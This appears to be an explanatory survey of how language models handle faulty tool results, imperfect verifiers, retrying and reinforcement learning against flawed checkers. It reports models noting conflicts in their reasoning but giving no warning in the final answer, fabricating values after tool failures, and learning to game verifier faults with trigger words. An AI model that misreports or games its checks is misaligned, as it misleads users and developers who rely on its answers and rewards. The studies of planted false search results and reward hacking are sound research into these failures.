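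Reitich's rule uses the break-even condition. Researchers measure how often a step corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones on problems with known solutions, and apply the step to new problems only if they expect a net gain. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 solved 84.9% of arithmetic problems by itself but only 64.9% when it was also given a worked solution from a Mistral model. Rates measured on other problems correctly predicted this loss, so the step failed the rule. For such predictions, the measured problems need to resemble the ones the step will later be used on. In a related experiment, the mix of easy and hard problems changed, and predictions from a single overall rate were off by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 when each difficulty level had its own rates.

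Declining to answer gives the fewest wrong answers in the table, 30 instead of 100, but it also withholds 90 right ones. If a right answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, declining beats never revising when a wrong answer loses more than 90/70, or about 1.3 points. It beats the third rule when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.9 points. The penalty for a wrong drug dose is far larger than that, and the penalty for a wrong film suggestion is probably smaller.

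## How false tool results enter the revised answer

A false tool result can supply a wrong replacement for the model's right answer, while a wrong verdict only marks the right answer as wrong and leaves the model to find a replacement. If a search returns a page with the wrong date, the model can copy the date into its answer, use it in a calculation or put it in its next query. A similar effect appeared in code repair, where models lost more accuracy when a faulty test gave them its wrong expected output as well as a wrong verdict.

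Even when a search correctly shows that the model's first answer is wrong, false content in the results can lead the model to a different wrong answer, this time with a source attached.

### One wrong date and three searches

Suppose a user asks who was mayor of a town when its river bridge opened. The model correctly answers "Holt", who was mayor in 1932, when the bridge opened. It then searches to check its answer. The table shows this invented case.

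| Search | Content of the page it returns | True? | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open? | A tourism site gives the year as 1923 | No, two digits are swapped | Accepts 1923 |
| Who was mayor in 1923? | The council's list of mayors names Reed | Yes | Replaces Holt with Reed |
| What did Mayor Reed do for the bridge? | A local history describes Reed's council voting for a bridge in 1923 | Yes | Takes this as confirmation |

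The final answer is that Reed was mayor when the bridge opened in 1923, with a citation to the council's list. It looks better supported than the original answer, "Holt", which had no source, because it includes a year, an official record and a second page that seems to fit. A user who opens the citation will find that Reed was mayor in 1923 but won't see the only false page, because the answer doesn't cite it.

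The second search provided no evidence about the opening date. The council's list has a mayor for every year, so the search would have returned a name for any year. The third search started from Reed and 1923, so it was likely to find something that connected them. A careful reader might have noticed that a bridge seldom opens in the year a council votes for it. The surest way to find the error is to identify which result changed the answer, then search again for the opening date without mentioning 1923.

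Experiments show that one false document can be enough to lead research agents, which search at length and write reports, to a false conclusion. *DRNOISE* (2026) kept the task, the true records and the search tool the same and added one plausible document that stated a false answer. Agents that adopted the false answer tended to search less and consult fewer records. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave false documents to three research systems, including Google's Gemini Deep Research. Models that judged the documents separately consistently classed them as misleading, but the research systems still endorsed the false conclusions in some reports. Adding more false documents after the first had little effect.

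### Faithful, misleading and absent results

Whether a tool helps depends on what it returns and on what the model would have answered without it. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured both by running the same agent in three conditions, with the same instructions, available actions and step limit. Only the text the tool returned differed. The agent received faithful results in the first condition, and paragraphs from other pages instead of the evidence it had asked for in the second. In the third, it received no evidence and had to rely on its fallback answer.

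The agents answered questions from HotpotQA and judged claims from FEVER. A smaller pilot used a calculator on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The misleading version of the calculator shifted whole-number results by about 10% and returned the same wrong value if the agent tried the calculation again. HotpotQA results are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answer, and the other results are percentages of correct answers.

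| Task and model | Faithful | Absent | Misleading | Faithful runs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 7% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 61% |
| GSM8K with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

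In every row, misleading results were worse than none. The last column is a calculation from the other three. Let *C*, *N* and *M* be the scores with faithful, absent and misleading results. If a share *g* of runs gets faithful results and the rest get misleading ones, the average score is *gC* + (1 − *g*)*M*. This is higher than the fallback score only if

*g* > (*N* − *M*)/(*C* − *M*).

On HotpotQA, the tool is worth using if at least 44% of runs are faithful for Qwen2.5-7B, or at least 79% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o has a better fallback answer, so it gains less from a working tool and loses more from a faulty one.

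A weak search engine doesn't explain the low scores with misleading results. When Zhang and colleagues used one that always supplied the right pages in the faithful condition, Qwen2.5-7B's score in that condition rose from 44.8 to 54.9, but its score with misleading results stayed below 5. When they tried a more plausible error, returning only pages on related subjects that lacked the needed facts, the model scored 9.5, still well below the 22.3 it reached with no evidence.

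These models date from 2024, and the corruption was severe, because the agent never received a faithful page however often it searched. The low scores also don't show that agents copied false answers. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps in the misleading condition, so many runs may have ended before it settled on an answer. Guessing among FEVER's three verdicts would be right about a third of the time, so Llama's 3.1% suggests that many runs ended with no verdict or with "not enough information", a reasonable response to irrelevant paragraphs. The calculator pilot is better evidence about false content, since an agent can copy a number that is 10% off straight into its answer.

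### Plausible errors and newer models

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models copy false search results. Fourteen models searched the web, but before they saw the results, another model rewrote them to support a chosen wrong answer, usually a value that had once been correct or that people easily confuse with the right one. The models gave that answer 68% of the time overall, and 56% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

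The researchers repeated the search test on 90 questions with four stronger models.

| Model | Gave the planted answer | Gave it on questions it had answered correctly without searching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

Each model answered each question only once, so these figures could be off by 10 to 20 points, and newer models have since come out. Still, given these figures, the problem probably did not disappear with the 2024 models.

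Some of this deference is sensible. If the question is who holds an office now, the model's training data may be out of date, and five search results that agree are good evidence. But facts that never change can't go out of date, and on questions about them the 14 models still abandoned a correct answer 54% of the time. Without searching, all of them answered correctly that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading altered results, several named Albert II, a monkey that flew on a rocket in 1949 but never reached orbit.

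Models adopt false tool results even in arithmetic, where they can do the calculation themselves. When a code tool returned a wrong number, the models adopted it on about a third of the problems they could solve unaided. Six models adopted 40.2% of such numbers when they came from the tool, but only 1.8% when the researchers presented the same outputs as information from the user. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call a tool, so the source of the number may not explain the whole gap.

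False results do more damage when one tool's output becomes another's input. In one set of tasks, six models had to find a fact, use it to look up a number in a table, and then calculate with that number. They were right 98% of the time when both tools worked. When both tools returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to between 20% and 26%.

### Noticing a silent error

When a tool fails silently, it returns a false result in the usual format with no error message, so the model can detect the error only from the content. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems along with answers from a broken calculator, each with a wrong digit, magnitude or sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented reasoning to justify it, and they were far less accurate than they were without a calculator.

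In that experiment, a simple warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. Spotting an error was also easier than correcting it. Without step-by-step reasoning or a warning, GPT-3.5 solved only 23% of the problems with a broken calculator. When it only had to accept or reject outputs, half of which were wrong, it made the right choice 79% of the time.

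Errors are harder to notice in the middle of a longer task. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into simulated services for tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. Telling two of the models to check every result had almost no effect on how often they caught silent errors. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction to check is less effective when the model is also carrying out a plan.

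The status a tool reports can matter more than the value it returns. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models tool results with no usable value. When the result had the status "error", no response was dishonest. When the status was "ok", up to 45.3% of responses stated a value the result couldn't support or invented a reason for declining to answer.

A model can mention a conflict in its reasoning and still adopt the false result without warning the user. Yang and colleagues examined 355 runs in which Qwen3-30B, with its reasoning turned on, adopted a wrong number from the code tool. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and contained the correct number in 73%, but none of the final answers included a warning. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the search and code answers that adopted false content included one. A user who sees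 only the final answer therefore misses the best clue that something went wrong.

Doubtful wording is also a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail later when it used more hedging words around its first tool call. Instructions that call for an action work somewhat better. When Yang and colleagues told six models to resolve conflicts with further tool calls, the models adopted planted answers less often, with the rate falling from 75.4% to 70.0% in search and from 40.2% to 30.4% with the code tool. Their accuracy hardly changed when the tool results were correct.

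### After the model rejects a result

Rejecting a false result leaves the model with its fallback answer, which may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a filter that fetched two results for every query and passed one to the agent only if the two shared enough words. Otherwise, it sent a message that the search had found nothing. They corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the results.

The filter never passed a corrupted result, but at the highest corruption rate it raised Qwen2.5-7B's HotpotQA score by only 5.9 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 4.8. Qwen2.5-7B could answer 60 of the 300 questions without evidence, and on those the filter raised its success rate by 50 points. On the other 240, the rate fell by 5.4 points, which could be due to chance. Llama scored only 2.9 without evidence, so it had few correct answers to fall back on.

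The filter's false rejections probably made things worse. With 70% corruption, about 384 of the 1,279 results should have been faithful, but the filter passed only 106. Two results usually matched in wording only if both were faithful, and both are faithful in about 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3). The filter therefore threw out most of the good evidence, and losing it does the most harm when the model's fallback answer is weak.

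### Recovery through later evidence

A model can recover from a false result if later results are faithful and relevant. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B misleading results only on its first search, it scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 44.8 when every result was faithful. But in another of their tests, a corrupted first result accounted for a large share of the model's losses, so recovery may depend on what the false result contains. GPT-4o was much less affected by a single bad result, but it failed when the bad results continued.

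A second check doesn't help if it has the same fault as the first. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested this with 24 questions about public data tables. After a first attempt with false data, all 48 new attempts with correct data were right, but none of the 48 that received the false data again was right. In a larger experiment that corrupted tool results at random, there were 101 runs in which an agent checked the data again and still gave the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had also returned false data.

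Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) report more hopeful results in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*. They reminded models of a wrong answer they had given earlier and supplied passages that contained the right one. Three of the four models repeated a confidently stated error in 3% of responses or fewer. The fourth, Nvidia's Nemotron, repeated it in 27.5%, and its accuracy was 16.1 points lower with the reminder than with the passages alone. In a smaller test, where a model had reviewed the passages to confirm that they settled each question, none of five models repeated the error in 90 responses.

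This is compatible with the collapse in the matched comparison, where the models never received decisive evidence. When Pagadala and colleagues supplied passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, the four models repeated a confidently stated error in 38% to 89% of responses. The error came from the model, not a tool, so the experiment doesn't show how readily models abandon a false search result.

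In an ordinary search, the model first has to find the decisive passage. Pagadala and colleagues placed a page with the answer at the top of the first search results, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Even when Nemotron had the passage from the start, in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it ran out of steps and returned no answer. In the bridge example, a page with the true opening date would probably have led the model to change its answer back to "Holt". But the model was unlikely to find one, because after the first search it searched only for information about 1923 and Reed.

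### Errors that stay in the context

False material can still influence a model that has rejected it, because the material remains in the model's context, the text it reads before it writes. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using reasoning problems that capable models solved only some of the time. Each model tried the problems from scratch, and also after reading one or two wrong solutions that it was told to verify first. The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition.

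| Model | From scratch | After one wrong solution | After two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 lost at most about six points on any of the four competitions tested, while most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points. The smaller GPT-OSS model lost more than half its accuracy. It also slowly got worse in a loop that repeatedly showed it its previous solution.

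Answers in the Game of 24 are arithmetic expressions, so their structure can be compared. Expressions that models wrote after reading a wrong solution resembled it more closely than those they wrote from scratch, even when the models were told that the solution was wrong. Some models recovered when they found the mistake themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. Correctly identifying a solution as wrong therefore does not always undo its effect on the revised answer.

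Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after judging a solution wrong. On problems from AIME 2024, another mathematics competition, this raised its accuracy after reading a wrong solution from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it scored without seeing one. The training made the model worse at using correct solutions.

These experiments did not measure how strongly a false web page influences a model, and the effect may be weaker than that of a full line of reasoning. Still, removing a false result is safer than labelling it false, and the system should also remove whatever followed from it. In the bridge example, deleting only the tourism site would leave two accurate pages about Reed and 1923, which would still give a model good reason to answer "Reed".

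## Retrying, combining checkers and training against a checker

In resampling, a system discards each rejected answer and asks the question again from scratch until the checker accepts one. This keeps false material from earlier attempts out of the model's context. Resampling works well with an exact checker, as it did when GPT-4 made repeated guesses at the Game of 24. But if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

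### Why retrying does not make an accepted answer safer

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and a model is right on half of its attempts at a question. In 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 500 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 91% of accepted answers are right. If the model is right on only 2% of its attempts, the verifier accepts 20 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so 17% of accepted answers are right.

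These figures are the same on the first attempt and the hundredth, because each attempt is a new draw with the same odds. Retrying raises the chance that the verifier will accept something, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. Let *g* be the chance that an attempt is right and the verifier accepts it, and *b* the chance that it is wrong and the verifier accepts it. With up to *N* attempts, the chance of ending with a right answer is

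*g*/(*g* + *b*) × (1 − (1 − *g* − *b*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, but the first never changes, so it sets a ceiling. For the model that is right on 2% of its attempts, *g* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.098:

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.8% | 88.2% |
| 10 | 12.1% | 59.4% | 28.5% |
| 50 | 16.9% | 82.9% | 0.2% |

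After 50 attempts, the user almost always has an accepted answer, and it is usually wrong.

Choosing among many attempts has a similar limit. Llama 3 8B attempted each of 128 competition mathematics problems 10,000 times, and at least one attempt was right for 98% of the problems. But when Iyengar took the model's most common answer to each problem, the score stayed near 43%.

### The ceiling for weaker models

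In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by retrying. They collected at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval task and 50 for each task in the similar MBPP benchmark. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge whether an accepted program was correct. From the results, they estimated how accurate each model would be with unlimited attempts.

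The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. One CodeGen-6B program, for example, wrongly cut off decimals but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Even with unlimited attempts, several models would be right less often than GPT-4o was with one.

Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests. Among 17 models, the share of wrong HumanEval programs that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. But a strong model also produces far fewer wrong programs, so a smaller share of its accepted programs can be wrong. To use invented accuracy figures, suppose GPT-4o is right 85% of the time and Vicuna 10%. In 100 attempts, GPT-4o then produces 85 right programs and about five wrong ones that pass, while Vicuna produces ten right programs and between one and two wrong ones that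 pass. About 5% of GPT-4o's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's. The measured rates also show that a verifier's false acceptance rate for one model may not hold for another.

### When another attempt does more harm than good

When a system works through many tasks, the answers it accepts on later attempts are less reliable than those it accepts at first. The odds for each task stay the same, but the easy tasks drop out early and leave the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model that has two kinds of task, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model gets 87% of its attempts right on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% right on hard ones. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results, where the last two columns cover only the tasks that reach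 each attempt:

| Attempt | Tasks that reach it | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 33.1% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| Third | 18.4% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

On the third attempt, the tests are more likely to accept a wrong program than a right one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. It should stop after one if the harm is twice as great, and it shouldn't try at all if the harm is ten times as great.

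Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real attempts by four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for every model, even if computing was free. When errors did less harm, the best number was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family. The researchers could not explain why the models differed.

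A system with a fixed budget can also solve more problems by leaving the hard ones for last. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each problem one attempt, removes those that pass, and sends the rest to the back of the queue. The paper proves that no other way of dividing independent attempts does better on average. With a faulty verifier, the advantage remains as long as the false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to less than 1. The method does not raise the maximum achievable on any one problem.

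### Which assumptions matter

The ceiling exists because the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. If it never does, *b* is zero, every accepted answer is right, and false rejections only lead to extra attempts. Proof checkers come close to this, so it makes sense to let a model try a formal proof thousands of times, although retrying can't solve a problem that the model never gets right.

The formula also assumes that the odds stay the same from one attempt to the next. Useful feedback or a different model can improve them, but switching models often helps less than expected because models tend to fail on the same problems. When Iyengar combined attempts by Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on the mathematics problems, the success rate rose by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the rise of about 5 points that would have occurred if the two models had failed independently.

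Some verifiers score each answer, and the system picks the one with the highest score. Its accuracy is then limited by how often the top-scoring answers are right. In Iyengar's comparison, one scoring system reached 86% to 93% on the MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for model judges that only accept or reject. On the GPQA science questions, it reached about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a verifier scores partial answers, small errors in the scores can build up over a long text unless the system can go back and delete earlier steps.

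Stroebl and colleagues assumed that the tests never reject a correct program and that the extended tests are always correct. Tests that a model writes for a new request often reject correct programs, which matters most when there is no second attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent solved 32.5% of the tasks with one attempt each. When a model judge filtered those attempts, the share solved fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent had no other attempts to replace them.

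### Several checkers with the same blind spot

Three checkers that each accept 10% of wrong answers, and err independently, would all accept a wrong answer only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three miss the same kind of error, they accept the same 10% of wrong answers that one checker would. Requiring every checker to agree also means rejecting more right answers. If each one independently rejects 10% of right answers, the three together reject 27%.

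*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far nine language models from seven developers were from being independent. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

Kohli calculated how strongly each pair of models' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that both models always err on the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges with average correlation φ, it is

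*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

For the nine judges, this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation where the judges erred independently. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy expected from independent judges. Even when all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

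Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. The judges' errors became more alike when they reasoned step by step before answering. Some of these errors are open to dispute, since a judge may have good reason to differ from most people on an ambiguous sentence. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

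*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions in online shops, found a similar number. Its panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it did beat each of its members. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family was worth more than adding a new prompt.

Whether more votes help depends on which answers most judges get wrong. Iyengar tested eight model judges on MATH-500 and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. A majority vote accepts such answers more reliably than a single judge does. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger relative increase. On GPQA,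 the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right ones by 7%, and the share of questions that ended with a right answer rose by up to 4.8 points. Extra votes raise the ceiling only if they multiply the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

Users can measure how much a second checker adds by running both checkers on answers known to be wrong and counting how many pass both. Two checkers that work differently, such as a program that substitutes an answer into an equation and a search for a published result, should be less likely to miss the same error than two models reading the same text.

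### Training against a verifier

Developers also use verifiers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely. Retrying doesn't change the model, but training can teach it to produce whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

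The effect depends on the kind of error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a verifier might flip one verdict in ten at random. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on the question or on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a certain word. A model can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, but it can't learn to trigger a random error.

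### How random errors slow learning

As before, *r* is the false rejection rate and *f* the false acceptance rate. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 − *r*, and a wrong one earns *f*. The training program compares answers with one another, so what counts is the difference:

*J* = 1 − *r* − *f*.

With a perfect verifier, *J* is 1. If the verifier rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.6. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, *J* is 0 and the rewards carry no information about correctness.

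Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for a simplified version of the training method. Let *w* be the share of a model's answers to a question that are wrong. It changes over time at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = −*η*(*J*/*σ*)*w*²(1 − *w*)²,

where *η* sets the size of the training steps and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive or zero, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. When *J* is above 0, wrong answers die out. When it is below 0, they take over. Random errors that leave *J* positive only slow the process down. The equation also shows that a model that never gets a question right (*w* = 1) learns nothing from it.

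When Rad and colleagues randomly flipped verdicts while training a small model to write Python, its accuracy rose if *J* was positive and fell if *J* was negative, as predicted. The type of error also mattered. According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, the model in these experiments reached 20.8% with a perfect verifier. At a *J* of 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances. Training runs end after a fixed time, so slower learning can produce a worse model.

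### Faults that a model learns to trigger

Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and added one fault at a time to the checker. The table shows how often two models gave the right answer on new sums after training.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
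| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

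Systematic false rejections did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic false acceptances did much more damage than random ones, even when the checker randomly accepted half of all wrong answers.

The two trigger words had different effects because of what the model wrote along with them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then usually worked through the sum as before. Once nearly all its answers earned a reward, training no longer pushed it to improve, so its accuracy levelled off. A model rewarded for "python" began to write code that it could not run, followed by an invented result. For the sum above, one such answer gave −33.05 instead of 79.637.

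Egashira and colleagues then tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers. The outcome depended mainly on how often a phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were right more or less often than average. Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", which comes from the instructions, the model copied the instructions over and over instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers but was rarer, and it disappeared without doing harm.

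These faults were artificial and the task was narrow, but the same pattern appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Why an error rate measured before training is too low

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are right and 800 are wrong. The checker accepts all the right ones, but eight of the wrong ones contain a word that makes the checker accept them too, so the false acceptance rate is 1%. Then suppose that training makes the model write only the kinds of answer that the checker accepted, in the same proportions. It would write 200 right answers for every eight wrong ones. It would be right 96% of the time, but the checker would accept all its remaining errors, so the false acceptance rate would have risen from 1% to 100% without any change to the checker.

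Training can do worse than this, because a model may learn the trigger more easily than the task. In the experiment where the checker accepted answers within a set distance of the true value, the false acceptance rate approached 100% by about step 50 of 500. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, the checker made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse, possibly because the rewards pushed them to aim consistently too high or too low.

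The initial rate is also a poor predictor of which models will find a fault. A version of Qwen2.5 that its developers had already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during the experiment, so the fault that ruined the other models had no effect on it.

Gupta and Joshi describe similar cases with less artificial verifiers. One model judge tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning, and after a model was trained against it, 94% of that model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. A third study involved no training, but its verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models and only 17% of those from strong ones. Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that errors rise during training against checkers that use an answer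 key, because the main evidence comes from verifiers without one.

### Results that seem to conflict

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their number. This explains several apparent contradictions. One study flipped the rewards for 40% of questions at random, and Qwen2.5 7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Another study found wrong answer keys destructive, but its wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, so training rewarded the model for errors it already tended to make.

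Some results remain hard to explain. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although *J* was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math 7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, when *J* was 0. The test problems may have been in its training data, since it could complete the text of more than half of them from the first 60%, and the gains mostly disappeared on a newer test. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

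*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a test of the ordinary faults of a real benchmark. Zhang trained a small Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, using the original tests as rewards in one set of runs and the extra tests from MBPP+ in the other. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the two sets of runs ended only 0.20 points apart. The share of false acceptances didn't grow during training.

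This fits the survey's distinction, because the model seems to have had no simple way to exploit the faults. Each weak test let through particular wrong programs for one task, and no single output pattern, such as writing "python", would have passed them all. The model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and training seems to have selected among them without teaching it new exploits. The main experiment covered models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, so larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the faults.

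Zhang also shows how to find weak tests before training. The method samples 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counts those that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. These counts closely tracked which tasks later rewarded incorrect programs. The method can find weaknesses that the untrained model's programs already exploit, but not those that the model only learns to exploit during training.

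### Limiting the damage

Using a correct verifier occasionally can prevent much of the harm. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth training step, models that would have levelled off mostly recovered. The "python" fault needed a correct verifier on every second step to prevent collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger words and learned to combine them with correct work.

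Repairing a judge helps until the model finds another weakness. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining a judge to reject the tricks that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses caused by false acceptances. But a new search found other tricks that worked on the repaired judge 9% to 31% of the time.

Developers therefore need to measure the verifier's error rates again on answers from the trained model, with a check that wasn't used in training. A user with black-box access usually doesn't know which verifier the developer used. If the user's own tests or model judge miss the same kinds of mistakes as that verifier, they may pass more of this model's mistakes than expected from their published error rates.

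## What checked outputs show about the model's next output

Reliable checks can show whether particular answers are right. Most users also want to know how much to trust answers that nobody has checked, including ones the model hasn't written yet.

### Why a clean record is not enough

Suppose a user checks 300 answers with a checker that never errs, and all 300 are right. The same record could come from a model that is right on every other question or from one that is wrong on all of them. As with testing a program, checking more cases doesn't remove the uncertainty about the unchecked ones.

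The faulty leap-year program, which calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year, is right for every year from 1901 to 2099. A user could check all 199 of those years without finding a mistake and still get a wrong answer for 2100.

This argument shows that users need an assumption to infer future answers from past ones, but not that every such assumption is unreasonable. People who test medicines or steel beams also make one, and they learn a great deal from their tests.

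### What 300 right answers show

Statisticians usually assume that the tester drew the checked questions at random from the same source as the future ones. If the model is wrong on a share *p* of questions from that source, the chance of finding no errors in 300 questions is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. For *p* = 1%, this is 4.9%. An error rate above 1% would produce a sample with no errors less than one time in 20, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper limit. For *n* questions with no errors, the limit is about 3/*n*.

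A model that fails on every question outside a fixed list of 300 would almost certainly fail this test, because to pass, its list would have to match questions the tester hadn't yet drawn. The tester must therefore draw the questions after the model is finished, just as the user of Freivalds' check must draw the random vector after seeing the answer.

The upper limit on the error rate *p* is higher if the checker misses some errors. If it misses 30% of them, it detects errors at a rate of only 0.7*p*. A sample with no detected errors then gives an upper limit of about 1% for 0.7*p*, or about 1.4% for *p*.

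| Share of errors the checker misses | 95% upper limit on the error rate after 300 clean cases |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 9.9% |

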